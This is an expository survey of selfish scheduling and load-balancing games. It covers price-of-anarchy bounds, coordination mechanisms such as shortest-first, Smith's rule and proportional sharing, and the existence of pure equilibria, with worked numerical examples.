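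The upper bound does not depend on the number of stages, even though a job can queue at each one. Chen and Huang show that a stage with $m_i$ servers adds at most $2 - 1/m_i$ times the longest job's processing time there. The longest job has to go through every stage even under a planner, so these delays add up to at most $2 - 1/m$ times the best makespan. The rest of the bound is the time all the work needs to get through the slowest stage, which the planner cannot avoid either.

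These figures measure greedy choices rather than equilibria. In one of Chen and Huang's examples, a long job goes first at stage one, but a short job overtakes it at stage two and blocks the single, very slow server at stage three. The long job finishes at 121.2, but it would have finished at 113 if its client had let the short job go first. The worst ratio for clients who look ahead in this way is still unknown.

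### Why the sum of waits stays within 2.5

The equilibrium is much closer to optimal when the planner measures the sum of waits instead of the makespan. In the 65-server example, the makespan is four times the best possible, but the sum of waits is 124, less than double the planner's 64. In larger versions of the example, the makespan ratio grows without bound, while the ratio of the sums approaches 2. This is because few servers are badly overloaded, and the many lightly loaded ones account for most of the sum.

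Suri, Tóth and Zhou proved that for jobs of equal length the ratio never exceeds 2.5, even if each client can reach only some servers and each server has its own slope and fixed delay. To see why when waits equal loads, let $n_j$ be the number of jobs on server $j$ at equilibrium and $o_j$ the number under the planner. A client that switched to its server in the planner's assignment would wait at most $n_j + 1$ there, and its present wait is no longer than that. Adding this up over all clients gives

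$$\sum_j n_j^2 \;\le\; \sum_j o_j\,(n_j + 1).$$

For whole numbers,

$$o\,(n+1) \;\le\; \tfrac53\,o^2 + \tfrac13\,n^2,$$

so the equilibrium sum is at most 5/3 of the planner's plus a third of itself, which makes it at most 5/2 of the planner's. Slopes and fixed delays do not change the result. The steps also work for mixed equilibria if one replaces each wait with its average. The bound is higher than the 4/3 for divisible work because of the $+1$: a whole job adds noticeably to the load it joins.

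Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2010) proved in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* that the bound cannot be improved, even though the same inequality also holds for games in which a player needs several resources at once. The second inequality is exact when $o = 1$ and $n$ is 1 or 2, which suggests how to build a bad case. The servers form a branching tree in which each server has two jobs, and each job could instead use its own server one level down, whose slope is two-thirds as large. If the slope above is $a$, a job waits $2a$ now and would wait $3 \times \tfrac23 a = 2a$ after moving. Below the tree are long chains of servers with one job each, and the slope halves at every step.

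The planner again moves every job down. Servers that had two jobs then contribute a quarter as much to the sum as before, and servers that had one job contribute the same amount. In a large version, each kind accounts for half of the planner's sum, so the ratio approaches $(4 + 1)/2$.

This construction relies on slopes that fall from level to level, so it does not work when servers have equal speeds. For identical servers, Suri, Tóth and Zhou lowered the upper bound to about 2.15 and found a case with a ratio of about 2.012. Caragiannis and colleagues then proved, partly with computer assistance, that the worst-case ratio is essentially 2.012. They drew each client as an arrow from its server in the planner's assignment to its server at equilibrium, and studied which patterns of arrows a bad case must contain.

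If every client can use every server, the ratio for jobs of equal length falls to 4/3. In *Utilitarian Resource Assignment*, Berenbrink, Goldberg and colleagues (2004) give an example where even the best equilibrium has a ratio nearly that high. Two jobs share a fast server that needs half a unit of time per job, so each waits 1 unit. The other server needs slightly more than 1 unit per job, so neither job moves there. A planner would put one job on each server, which cuts the total wait from 2 units to just over 1.5.

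### Jobs of different lengths, counted by unit of work

Whole numbers no longer help when lengths differ, but a similar argument works for the per-unit sum. Let $E$ be its value at equilibrium and $O$ its value under the planner, and let $o_j$ now stand for the planner's load. Each unit of work in job $i$ would wait at most $\ell_j + p_i$ on the planner's server, so

$$E \;\le\; \sum_j o_j\,\ell_j + \sum_j o_j^2 \;\le\; \sqrt{E\,O} + O.$$

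The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If we divide by $O$ and write $x$ for $\sqrt{E/O}$, we get $x^2 \le x + 1$. So $x$ is at most the golden ratio, about 1.618, and $E/O$ is at most its square, about 2.618. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this bound is tight too.

*The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2022) examines more generally when limiting each client to one server lowers the worst ratio. For jobs of different lengths, it generally does not, provided the servers' waiting functions can be stretched or shrunk freely. If the waits that depend on load also grow without limit, letting every client choose any server does not lower the ratio either. The table gives the worst ratios for pure equilibria when waits are linear in load. For jobs of different lengths, it uses the per-unit sum.

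| Access and servers | Equal lengths | Different lengths, per unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all, identical | 1 | 9/8 |
| Open to all, different | 4/3 | 2.618 |
| Restricted, identical | 2.012 | between 2.5 and 2.618 |
| Restricted, different | 2.5 | 2.618 |

An operator who can make all servers identical and open them to everyone therefore gains a great deal. If the operator does only one of these, the worst case is still at least 2.5 when job lengths differ. The 9/8 comes from the three-server example, where the equilibrium that puts the two long jobs together has a value of 54 against 48.

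Bilò and Vinci also give a formula for identical open servers with other waiting functions. In the worst case, some servers each have two equal jobs, and the rest each have half as much load, made up of very small jobs. If waiting time is the square of the load, the worst-case ratio rises to 1.41. The formula also covers clients who ignore small gains. With linear waits, if clients move only when doing so would cut their wait by a factor of more than 1.1, the worst-case ratio rises from 1.125 to about 1.21.

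### Jobs of different lengths, counted by job

Berenbrink and colleagues use the same clients but count each job once in the sum, whatever its length. With this change, no constant bounds the ratio of the equilibrium sum to the lowest possible sum. Suppose two identical servers share 100 jobs, two of length 10,000 and 98 of length 1. At equilibrium the long jobs are on different servers, since either would gain by leaving the other, and the short jobs divide evenly between them. Every job waits 10,049, so the sum is 1,004,900. A planner would put the long jobs on one server and the short jobs on the other, which reduces the sum to 49,604, about a twentieth of the equilibrium sum, but almost doubles the makespan to 20,000.

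This equilibrium is the best possible assignment by both makespan and the per-unit sum. It is also the only equilibrium, apart from relabelling, so the loss doesn't come from clients settling on the wrong one. In general, Berenbrink and colleagues prove that if job lengths lie between 1 and $p_{\max}$, the per-job sum is at most $4p_{\max}$ times the planner's, even on servers of different speeds. In their example with $n$ jobs, the ratio is at least $n/5$ when the longest job is $n^2$ times the shortest.

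They also point out that the best equilibrium always has the optimal makespan, though others may be much worse. All equilibria may be far from the optimal per-job sum, but on identical servers none has a sum more than three times another's. A job longer than the average load $A$ has a server to itself in every equilibrium, so its wait never changes. Any other job, of length $p$, waits at least $p$ and at least $A/2$, because no server has a load below $A/2$. It waits at most $A + p$, because otherwise it could shorten its wait by moving to a server with no more than the average load. This upper limit is at most three times the larger of the two lower limits.

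The largest gap they found between two equilibria is a factor of about 5/3. A small version of the example has six servers, with six jobs of length 60, six of length 30 and 61 of length 1. In one equilibrium, the jobs are sorted by length: three servers take two of the longest jobs each, two servers take three of the middle length each, and one server takes all the short jobs. In the other, every server gets a mixture. The sorted equilibrium has a lower per-job sum (4,981 against 7,313) but a longer makespan (120 against 101).

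The same reversal appears in how hard each measure is to optimise. On identical servers, the planner can always minimise the per-job sum by sorting the jobs by length and cutting the list into one block for each server. Berenbrink and colleagues find the best cuts in time proportional to $n^2 m$, whereas minimising the makespan is NP-hard.

### Paying for the delay to others

As with divisible work, an operator could charge each client for the delay it causes others. A move then benefits the client exactly when it lowers the planner's per-job sum, so the planner's best assignment becomes an equilibrium. But in the example with 100 jobs, the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium. Moving one long job would raise the sum by 20,000, and moving one short job would raise it by 2. The sum falls only if at least three clients move together, for example if one long job swaps places with two short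 ones.

Li and Ma (2026), in *The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games*, measured how bad such equilibria can be when there are at most $M$ shared servers. Their motivating case is drones that send computing work to ground stations or do it on board, so a client may also have a private option with a fixed cost. Servers may differ in speed and clients in which servers they can reach. If the longest job is at most $\kappa$ times the shortest, the worst ratio grows in proportion to

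$$\kappa^{\,1 - 2^{-M}}.$$

The exponent is 1/2 for one shared server, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three. More servers allow worse equilibria, but the inefficiency never grows faster than $\kappa$. The number of clients does not matter. Li and Ma constructed their worst cases and do not suggest that such cases are common, but they also found inefficient equilibria when they enumerated 2,800 small artificial games.

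An example with one shared server shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a job of length 10,000 runs on the server at a cost of 10,000, the same as it would cost to run privately. A hundred jobs of length 1 run privately at 10,000 each, because joining the long job would cost each of them 10,002. The total is 1,010,000. If the long job ran privately and the short jobs shared the server, the total would be 20,000, about a fiftieth as much. But the jobs stay where they are, because the long job saves nothing by leaving and no short job will join while the long job is there.

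## Choosing the order in which a server runs its jobs

In the last example, clients keep their short jobs off the shared server because no job there finishes until the server's entire load is done. If the server instead runs its jobs one at a time, shortest first, a short job there finishes within 100 units of time. Running it privately takes 10,000, so clients put all hundred short jobs on the shared server. The long job would finish there at 10,100, so its client runs it privately for 10,000. The total completion time falls from 1,010,000 to 15,050, without any charges.

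Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati proposed designing queue rules with this aim and called them coordination mechanisms. *Decentralized utilitarian mechanisms for scheduling games* (Cole, Correa and colleagues, 2015) contrasts them with tolls and with routing some users centrally, both of which require knowledge of the whole system. A queue rule needs only information about the jobs that have chosen the server, and it involves no payments.

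The simplest rules use no information beyond how long each of a server's jobs takes on that server. The server can run the shortest job first, the longest first, or all jobs in a random order. It can also run them at the same time. Under equal sharing, every unfinished job gets the same share of the server's time. If each job's share is instead proportional to its length, all jobs finish together. We call this the full-load rule, and the previous section assumed it throughout.

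### Four jobs under five rules

Take the jobs of lengths 1, 1, 1 and 3 on two identical servers again, this time with a separate client for each job. Under shortest-first, longer jobs never delay shorter ones, so we can work out where each job goes, starting with the shortest. The first two short jobs take a server each and finish at 1. The third goes behind either of them and finishes at 2. The long job does best behind a single short job, where it finishes at 4. This is the planner's schedule with the lowest total, 8.

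Under longest-first, the long job runs first on its server and finishes at 3. A short job behind it would finish at 4, so all three short jobs go to the other server, where the last one finishes at 3. This is the planner's schedule with the lowest makespan.

| Queue rule | Equilibrium | Total | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | {1, 3}, {1, 1} | 8 | 4 |
| Longest first | {3}, {1, 1, 1} | 9 | 3 |
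| Random order | {3}, {1, 1, 1} | 9 | 3 |
| Equal sharing | {1, 3}, {1, 1} | 10 | 4 |
| Full load | {3}, {1, 1, 1} | 12 | 3 |

Immorlica, Li and colleagues (2006) proved in *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Scheduling* that when jobs choose servers selfishly, the equilibria are exactly the schedules a greedy planner could produce. Under shortest-first, the planner repeatedly places the job that can finish soonest. Under longest-first, it repeatedly places the longest remaining job on the server where that job would finish soonest. The longest-first result assumes that the servers are not unrelated.

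On identical servers, every pure equilibrium under shortest-first has the lowest possible total. If clients choose servers at random, the total can be $3/2 - 1/(2m)$ times as high, where $m$ is the number of servers, according to Hoeksma and Uetz (2018) in *The price of anarchy for utilitarian scheduling games on related machines*. Under longest-first, selfish clients reach the same schedules as the planner's longest-first method, which does not always minimize the makespan.

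### Ratios for the makespan

Immorlica and colleagues collected and extended the known ratios for four of the rules, and Cohen and colleagues added equal sharing. The table shows the ratio of the makespan in the worst pure equilibrium to the planner's best makespan. Entries with a logarithm, and the entries $m$ in the last column, are rates of growth.

| Queue rule | Identical servers | Different speeds | Restricted access | Unrelated servers |
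|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | $2 - \frac{2}{m+1}$ | $\log m/\log\log m$ | $\log m/\log\log m$ | no limit |
| Random order | $2 - \frac{2}{m+1}$ | $\log m/\log\log m$ | $\log m/\log\log m$ | $m$ |
| Equal sharing | $2 - \frac{1}{m}$ | $\log m$ | $\log m$ | $m$ |
| Shortest first | $2 - \frac{1}{m}$ | $\log m$ | $\log m$ | $m$ |
| Longest first | $\frac43 - \frac{1}{3m}$ | 1.52 to 1.59 | $\log m$ | no limit |

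The first two rows agree in three columns because, when a job's length is the same on every server, moving shortens its expected finishing time under a random order exactly when it would shorten its finishing time under the full-load rule. In a random order, a job waits on average for half of the other work on its server, so its expected finishing time is half the sum of the server's load and the job's own length.

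Longest-first does best on identical servers and on servers of different speeds because the short jobs, which are in effect placed last, fill the gaps the long ones leave. However, it gives clients a reason to make their jobs longer. In the four-job example, the last short job finishes at 3. If its client pads it with 0.1 units of useless work, it overtakes the other short jobs and finishes at 1.1. Under shortest-first, padding can only move a job back in the queue. Random order and equal sharing do not use job lengths, so Cohen and colleagues suggest them for cases where the lengths are unknown or clients' reports of them can't be trusted.

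On unrelated servers, the rules lead to different outcomes in the earlier example of two swapped jobs. Each job needs 1 unit of time on one server and 1,000 on the other, and each is on its slow server. Under longest-first, a job that moved would wait behind the other job's 1,000 units, so both stay, as they do under the full-load rule. Under shortest-first, a job that moved would run first and finish at time 1. It would finish at time 2 under equal sharing and at an expected time of 501 in a random order, so jobs move under all three of these rules.

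Under shortest-first, the makespan is at most $m$ times the optimum, even on unrelated servers. In the greedy construction, each new job raises the makespan by at most the time it needs on its fastest server. The makespan is therefore at most the sum of these times, and any schedule on $m$ servers takes at least $1/m$ of that sum.

Running jobs in a random order can also make the makespan worse than the best possible by a factor that grows like $m$. Immorlica and colleagues' example has 11 servers and ten groups of nine jobs. Each group occupies its own server, where each job takes 1 unit, but on the eleventh server each would take only 1/121. The eleventh server runs ten other jobs, each of which takes 1 unit there and would also take 1 unit on one of the group servers, a different one for each job. A group job expects to finish at 5 and would expect to finish slightly later on the eleventh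 server. The other ten expect to finish at 5.5 on either server, so no job gains by moving. The makespan is 10, but swapping the groups and the ten jobs would reduce it to 1.

Restricted access defeats every deterministic rule that breaks ties the same way on all servers. Suppose eight jobs of length 1 share eight identical servers. Job 1 can use all of them, job 2 the first seven, and so on down to job 8, which can use only server 1. If ties favour the lower number, this is an equilibrium:

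| Server | Jobs in order | Finishing times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 to 8 | none | – |

Jobs 1 to 4 are at the front of their queues and would not finish sooner by moving to the empty servers, which they could use. The other jobs cannot use those servers. A planner would give each job its own server, reducing the makespan from 4 to 1. Doubling the number of servers adds 1 to the equilibrium makespan, so the ratio grows like $\log m$.

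### Rules that know how long a job takes elsewhere

A server can deter badly placed jobs if it also knows how long each of its jobs would take on other servers. A job's inefficiency on a server is its running time there divided by its shortest running time on any server. Azar, Jain and Mirrokni used inefficiency to reduce the ratio on unrelated servers from order $m$ to order $\log m$, but their rule sometimes has no pure equilibrium. In *Efficient coordination mechanisms for unrelated machine scheduling*, Caragiannis (2011) achieved the same order with a rule that always has a pure equilibrium. Another of his rules achieves order $\log m/\log\log m$, but he could not establish whether it always has one.

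These rules deliberately delay jobs, even if the server has to stand idle. *An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2016) gives a rule under which a job finishes no earlier than the server's load times the $d$th root of the job's inefficiency, where the designer chooses the whole number $d$. In the example of the swapped jobs, with $d = 3$, a job alone on its slow server finishes at 10,000 instead of 1,000. It would finish at about 1,443 on its fast server, even with the other job still there, so it moves. The worst ratio is of order $\log m$, and some equilibrium is always within a constant factor of the planner's makespan.

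No natural rule has a constant ratio for the makespan on unrelated servers. Cole and colleagues attribute this result to Abed and Huang, who proved in 2012 that the best achievable ratio is of order $\log m/\log\log m$, even if servers can share time or use randomness. A planner can use a fast algorithm that stays within a factor of 2. For the total completion time, simple rules have constant ratios.

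### Smith's rule and the total completion time

Let job $i$ again have importance $a_i$ and finishing time $C_i$, and let the planner minimise the sum of $a_i C_i$. Smith's rule runs the jobs with the most importance per unit of time first. This minimises the sum for any given assignment of jobs to servers, so the rule is an obvious candidate for ordering each server's queue. Cole and colleagues proved that its worst ratio on unrelated servers is exactly 4.

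In the eight-server example, all jobs are equally important and equally long, so the tie-break decides their order under Smith's rule. The finishing times add up to 15, compared with 8 under the planner. In larger versions, the ratio of these totals approaches 2. To reach 4, Cole and colleagues use a construction by Correa and Queyranne that adds groups of jobs with the same staircase of options. The second group is a quarter as large as the first, the third a ninth as large, and so on. Because all the jobs have length 1, changing the order by length or importance would not help. Cole and colleagues report that no deterministic rule can improve on 4 if it runs jobs one after another and releases each as soon as it finishes.

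The proof of the upper bound represents each schedule as a list of functions, one per server. For server $j$, let $f_j(y)$ be the total importance of the jobs on that server whose length divided by importance is at least $y$. If all jobs have importance 1, this is the number of jobs of length at least $y$, so a server with jobs of lengths 1 and 3 has $f_j(y) = 2$ for $y \le 1$ and $f_j(y) = 1$ for $1 < y \le 3$.

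To compare two schedules, multiply their functions for each server, integrate over $y$, and add up the results. This gives an inner product, written $\langle f, g\rangle$. Two jobs $i$ and $k$ on the same server contribute

$$a_i\,a_k\,\min\!\left(\frac{p_i}{a_i},\,\frac{p_k}{a_k}\right),$$

which is the weighted delay that the job in front causes the one behind under Smith's rule. In $\langle f, f\rangle$, each pair's delay appears twice, and each job's own $a_i p_i$ appears once. If $C$ is the schedule's weighted total and $\eta$ is the sum of all $a_i p_i$, then

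$$\langle f, f\rangle = 2C - \eta.$$

For the jobs of lengths 1 and 3, the total is 5, $\eta$ is 4, and the integral is $4 + 2 = 6$.

Now let $f$ describe an equilibrium and $f^*$ the planner's schedule, with $C^*$ and $\eta^*$ for the planner's values. A client that moved alone to its server in the planner's schedule would wait for its own job and for some of the jobs already there. Adding these costs over all clients gives at most $\langle f, f^*\rangle + \eta^*$. Since no client gains by moving,

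$$C \;\le\; \langle f, f^*\rangle + \eta^* \;\le\; \langle f^*, f^*\rangle + \tfrac14\langle f, f\rangle + \eta^* \;\le\; 2C^* + \tfrac12 C.$$

The second step uses the inequality $uv \le u^2 + v^2/4$, as in the bound for divisible work. The last step replaces the inner products with totals. Therefore, $C$ is at most $4C^*$.

### Why sharing time helps

Cole and colleagues improve on Smith's rule by delaying jobs. Their proportional sharing divides the server's time among unfinished jobs in proportion to their importance, whereas the full-load rule divides it in proportion to their length. For any fixed assignment, no job finishes earlier than under Smith's rule, and most finish later. Yet the worst ratio falls from 4 to 2.618, even when compared against a planner who uses Smith's rule.

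The extra wait equals the delay that the job would otherwise cause the jobs behind it. For example, a server might have jobs of lengths 1, 1, 2 and 3. The jobs are equally important, so proportional sharing is the same as equal sharing.

| Job | Finish, shortest first | Delay it causes others | Finish, equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

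The jobs queued behind a server's first job don't delay it under shortest-first, but they do under equal sharing, so its client has a reason to look for a less crowded server. In the eight-server example, job 1 would now finish at time 4 on server 1, so its client moves it to an empty server. The worst equilibrium under equal sharing has two jobs on each of two servers and one on each of four others. Its total completion time is 12, compared with 15 under shortest-first, even though each of the two crowded servers finishes one of its jobs later than it would under shortest-first.

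A charge of this kind cannot always produce the planner's assignment. A server has information only about its own jobs, so the charge cannot reflect how one client's choice affects jobs on other servers.

Sharing gives a better ratio because both jobs in a pair are now delayed, which makes the total exactly $\langle f, f\rangle$. The chain of inequalities then ends with $2C^* + \frac14 C$, which gives a ratio of 8/3, and a better choice of constants lowers it to 2.618. If all jobs are equally important, the ratio falls to 2.5 because job counts are whole numbers. The ratios 2.618 and 2.5 are both tight. For the makespan on unrelated servers, however, equal sharing is no better than shortest-first.

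A random order can provide a similar incentive with less wasted time. Under Cole and colleagues' Rand rule, the server first picks which job runs last, with probabilities proportional to each job's time divided by its importance. It then fills the remaining places from back to front in the same way. With equally important jobs of lengths 1 and 3, the short job goes first three times out of four. The expected total completion time is 5.5, compared with 5 under shortest-first and 6 under equal sharing.

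| Queue rule | Worst ratio is at most | Worst ratio is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's rule | 4 | 4 |
| Proportional sharing | 2.618 | 2.618 |
| Equal sharing, equal importance | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rand | 32/15, about 2.133 | 5/3 |

Rand's ratio falls to $\pi/2$, about 1.571, when each job's own length is negligible next to its wait. The probabilities matter, because a uniformly random order can lose a factor of order $m$. Randomness also gives Rand a ratio below 13/6, about 2.167. Cole and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can achieve a ratio lower than 13/6 if it cannot tell identical jobs apart and never holds a job beyond the time the server needs to run all its jobs.

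*Selfish, Local and Online Scheduling via Vector Fitting* (2025) derives the bounds of 4, 2.618 and 32/15 from a single optimisation problem and extends them to jobs that need several servers at once. It also lowers Rand's bound to 2 when every job's importance is proportional to its length on every server. The bound is also 2 in general if the planner must use Rand on each server too.

These games can also help a central scheduler. Cole and colleagues simulate the game under proportional sharing, with an extra delay for each job equal to its own length. Near an equilibrium, the weighted total is at most slightly more than four times the optimum. The scheduler then keeps the assignment but switches to Smith's rule, which halves the total. This gives a fast local search within a factor of $2 + \varepsilon$ of the optimum. The 2025 paper reports a factor of about 1.81 for a later local search.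 Tong and Xu's linear programming method still does better, with a factor of about 1.32.

An operator with a forecast of demand can set deliberate delays more precisely. In *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026) use such a forecast to decide how much to lengthen waits in congestion games. When waits are affine and players cannot split their work, one setting of their mechanism gives an equilibrium with the planner's best total if the forecast is right. If the forecast is wrong, the same setting gives an equilibrium with a total within a factor of 4 of the best. Other equilibria may be worse in either case. They also prove that a mechanism that makes every equilibrium optimal under a correct forecast can be arbitrarily bad under a wrong one.

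### Shortest-first on servers of different speeds

When jobs are equally important and servers differ only in speed, the ratio for shortest-first is well below 4. Hoeksma and Uetz place it between $e/(e-1)$ (about 1.58) and 2.

A small version of their lower-bound example has one server of speed 2, four of speed 1, and jobs of lengths 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If all jobs use the fast server, they finish at times 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. No job would finish sooner on an empty slow server, so this is an equilibrium, with a total completion time of 31.5. A planner would leave only the two longest jobs on the fast server and give each of the others its own slow server, for a total of 24. The ratio of the two totals is 1.31, and it approaches 1.58 as the fast server gets faster and the number of slow ones grows.

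For the upper bound, they again let each client move alone to its server in the planner's schedule. The jobs' own processing times there add up to at most the planner's total. The rest of each job's completion time is spent waiting for shorter jobs already on that server. If the planner puts $z$ longer jobs on a server of speed $s$, a job of length $p$ already there delays each of them by $p/s$ and adds $zp/s$ to the waits. The planner's multipliers are the smallest available, so this is no more than the same job contributes to the planner's total. The waits therefore also add up to at most the planner's total, which gives the factor of 2. Hoeksma and Uetz report that several years of attempts have not closed the gap between 1.58 and 2.

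Longest-first is the best of the simple rules for the makespan on such servers, but no constant bounds its ratio for the total completion time. In the earlier case of two jobs of length 10,000 and 98 jobs of length 1 on two identical servers, shortest-first and longest-first both give each server one long job and 49 short ones, for a makespan of 10,049. The total is 22,548 under shortest-first. Longest-first makes every short job wait for a long one, which raises the total to 1,002,450, more than 44 times as much.

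### When each server has its own priority list

Servers may also rank jobs by something other than length, such as their owners' status, and different servers may use different rankings. *Congestion Games with Resource-Dependent Priority Lists* (Vijayalakshmi, Schröder and Tamir, 2019) measures the results by both total and longest completion time, for jobs that can use every server. Its table covers four classes of game that always have a pure equilibrium. In the table, $n$ is the number of jobs, and all entries except numbers and $2 - 1/m$ are rates of growth.

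| Class | Makespan | Total completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs of equal length | 1 | 1 |
| Two servers | 1.618 | $n$ |
| Identical servers | $2 - 1/m$ | $n/m$ |
| Same list on every server | $m$ | $n$ |

On identical servers, every equilibrium is a possible result of Graham's list scheduling, so the makespan stays below twice the optimum whatever order the lists put the jobs in. That bound doesn't hold for the total completion time, because a list can put long jobs ahead of many short ones. With two servers, the makespan is at worst 1.618 times the optimum, which occurs when one server is 1.618 times as fast as the other.

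Weighting each job by its length, so that every unit of work counts equally, removes most of the difference. Every order then satisfies Smith's rule, and Vijayalakshmi and colleagues show that the ratio is at most 4 for any lists.

The operator cannot easily steer clients to a good equilibrium. On identical servers, a greedy algorithm finds some equilibrium quickly, but it is NP-hard to find one whose makespan is within a factor smaller than $2 - 1/m$ of the best equilibrium's. For the total completion time, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a constant factor unless P = NP.

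### Rules that leave clients switching forever

If all servers run jobs in the same order, a pure equilibrium always exists, because no later job can delay an earlier one. The first job in the order takes its best server, the second takes its best server given that choice, and so on.

When servers run the shortest job first, clients settle even on unrelated servers, where a job's length, and so its place in the order, can differ from server to server. The job that can finish soonest settles first, because any job that could later get ahead of it would have to be shorter on that server, and so could have finished even sooner. Immorlica and colleagues use this argument to show that clients settle after at most $n$ rounds in which each may move once to its best server.

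| Queue rule | Identical, different speeds or restricted access | Unrelated servers |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | always an equilibrium | always |
| Shortest first | always | always |
| Equal sharing | always | always |
| Longest first | always | sometimes none |
| Random order, equal chances | always | always for two servers; moves can cycle for three or more |

Cole and colleagues proved that proportional sharing and Rand always have a pure equilibrium too. For each, half the weighted total plus half of $\eta$ is a potential function: when a client moves, it changes by exactly as much as that client's weighted cost. Correa and Queyranne found a case with no pure equilibrium under Smith's rule, although that rule is better for any fixed assignment.

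Vijayalakshmi and colleagues give an example with no pure Nash equilibrium. Server 1 has speed 1, and servers 2 and 3 have speed 1/2. The jobs have lengths 5, 4, 4.5, 9.25 and 2. Server 1 runs them in that order, and the other two run them in the order 2, 9.25, 4, 4.5, 5. The job of length 5 always finishes earliest on server 1, and we can place the job of length 2 on server 3. The longest job then chooses between servers 1 and 2, but whichever it chooses, the jobs of lengths 4 and 4.5 respond in a way that makes the other server better for it.

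| Longest job is on | Job of length 4 goes to | Job of length 4.5 goes to | Longest job finishes at | It could finish at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | server 2 | server 1 | 18.75 | 18.5 on server 2 |
| Server 2 | server 1 | server 3 | 18.5 | 18.25 on server 1 |

When the longest job moves to server 2, the job of length 4 goes back to server 1, which makes the job of length 4.5 move to server 3. The longest job would then have less work ahead of it on server 1, so it returns there, and the others go back to where they were. The longest job finishes only a quarter of a unit sooner each time it moves, but the clients never stop moving. Deciding whether a given set of jobs and lists has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

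An equilibrium may exist even if jobs can keep switching servers forever. Cohen and colleagues give an example of such switching with four jobs on three unrelated servers, each of which runs its jobs in a random order. Job A needs 90 units of time on server 1 and 84 on server 2, B needs 96 and 2, and C needs 138 and 100. Job D needs 254 on server 2 and 300 on server 3. A sequence of eight moves, each shortening the moving job's expected finishing time, returns the jobs to where they started.

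| Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Next move | Mover's expected finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C | D | A to 2 | from 138 to 134 |
| B | A, C | D | B to 2 | from 96 to 94 |
| – | A, B, C | D | C to 1 | from 143 to 138 |
| C | A, B | D | D to 2 | from 300 to 297 |
| C | A, B, D | – | B to 1 | from 171 to 165 |
| B, C | A, D | – | A to 1 | from 211 to 207 |
| A, B, C | D | – | C to 2 | from 231 to 227 |
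| A, B | C, D | – | D to 3 | from 304 to 300 |

In the fifth row, A could also gain by moving to server 1, which would cut its expected finish time from 212 to 159. That move would produce an equilibrium, with A and C on server 1 and B and D on server 2, so whether the clients reach an equilibrium depends on who moves first.

### Jobs whose length depends on when they start

In April 2026 Borenstein and Tamir showed that even identical servers may have no equilibrium if waiting shortens some jobs by more than the time waited. If job lengths are fixed, identical servers always have an equilibrium, whatever their priority lists. Suppose instead that a job's length is 10 minus twice its starting time, with a minimum of 1. It finishes at 10 if it starts at once, but at 6 if it starts at 4, so its client may prefer a server with a queue. When such jobs are present, deciding whether an equilibrium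 exists is NP-complete.

If jobs grow while they wait, equilibria still exist on identical servers, but the makespan can be very high. Suppose every job's length increases by 1 for each unit of time before it starts, and a single server has one job with a basic length of 1 and nine with a basic length of 0. If the job with basic length 1 runs first, the others finish at times 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. If it runs last, all ten jobs finish by time 1. With $m$ identical servers, a common priority list and a growth rate of $a$ for every job, the price of anarchy can grow like $(1+a)^{n/m}$.

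Running jobs in order of basic length, shortest first, reduces the worst ratio to

$$\frac{2m + am - 1}{m + a},$$

which stays below $2 + a$ however many jobs there are. When $a = 0$, it is the familiar $2 - 1/m$. For jobs that shrink, but never fast enough to make waiting worthwhile, the ratio can reach $3 - 1/m$ under arbitrary lists. Borenstein and Tamir lower it to 2 by running the jobs that shrink most slowly first, so that the others have time to get shorter.

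## When a client owns several indivisible jobs

A client with several indivisible jobs may place them differently depending on whether it wants to minimize their total or longest completion time, while a client with one job prefers the same server either way. Suppose two identical servers run the shortest job first. One client has jobs of lengths 1, 1, 1 and 3, and another has a single job of length 2 on server B. The table shows the first client's best placement under each objective.

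| Owner minimises | Server A | Server B | Owner's total | Owner's latest finish | Rival finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1, 3 | 1, 1, rival | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Latest finish | 3 | 1, 1, 1, rival | 9 | 3 | 5 |

In both cases the rival gains by moving to server A, where it would finish at 3 in the first case and at 2 in the second. The owner would then swap its jobs between the servers, and the rival would move back. There is no pure equilibrium under either objective.

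If each job had its own client, they could settle with jobs of length 1, 1 and 3 on server A and jobs of length 1 and 2 on server B. But a client that owned the long job and the second short job on A would move that short job to B. The short job would still finish at 2, and the long job would finish at 4 instead of 5. The move would also make a rival's length-2 job finish at 4 instead of 3, but the owner ignores that delay.

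### Coalitions that add up their members' waits

Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games*, give the examples of a shipping firm that routes a whole fleet of lorries and an internet provider that owns many routers. They credit the idea of coalitions in congestion games to two earlier papers, by Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler and by Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis. As Fotakis, Kaporis and Spirakis describe in *Atomic Congestion Games* (2008), Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler have each coalition minimise the total delay of its members. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis use the same objective in their potential function for linear delays.

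On separate servers with jobs of equal length, this potential is the function that total-wait clients minimise when they can divide their work. It remains a potential when clients can only place whole jobs, so a pure equilibrium exists. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky proved that if at least one coalition has two members and at least one client acts alone, an exact potential exists only when each extra job lengthens the wait by the same amount.

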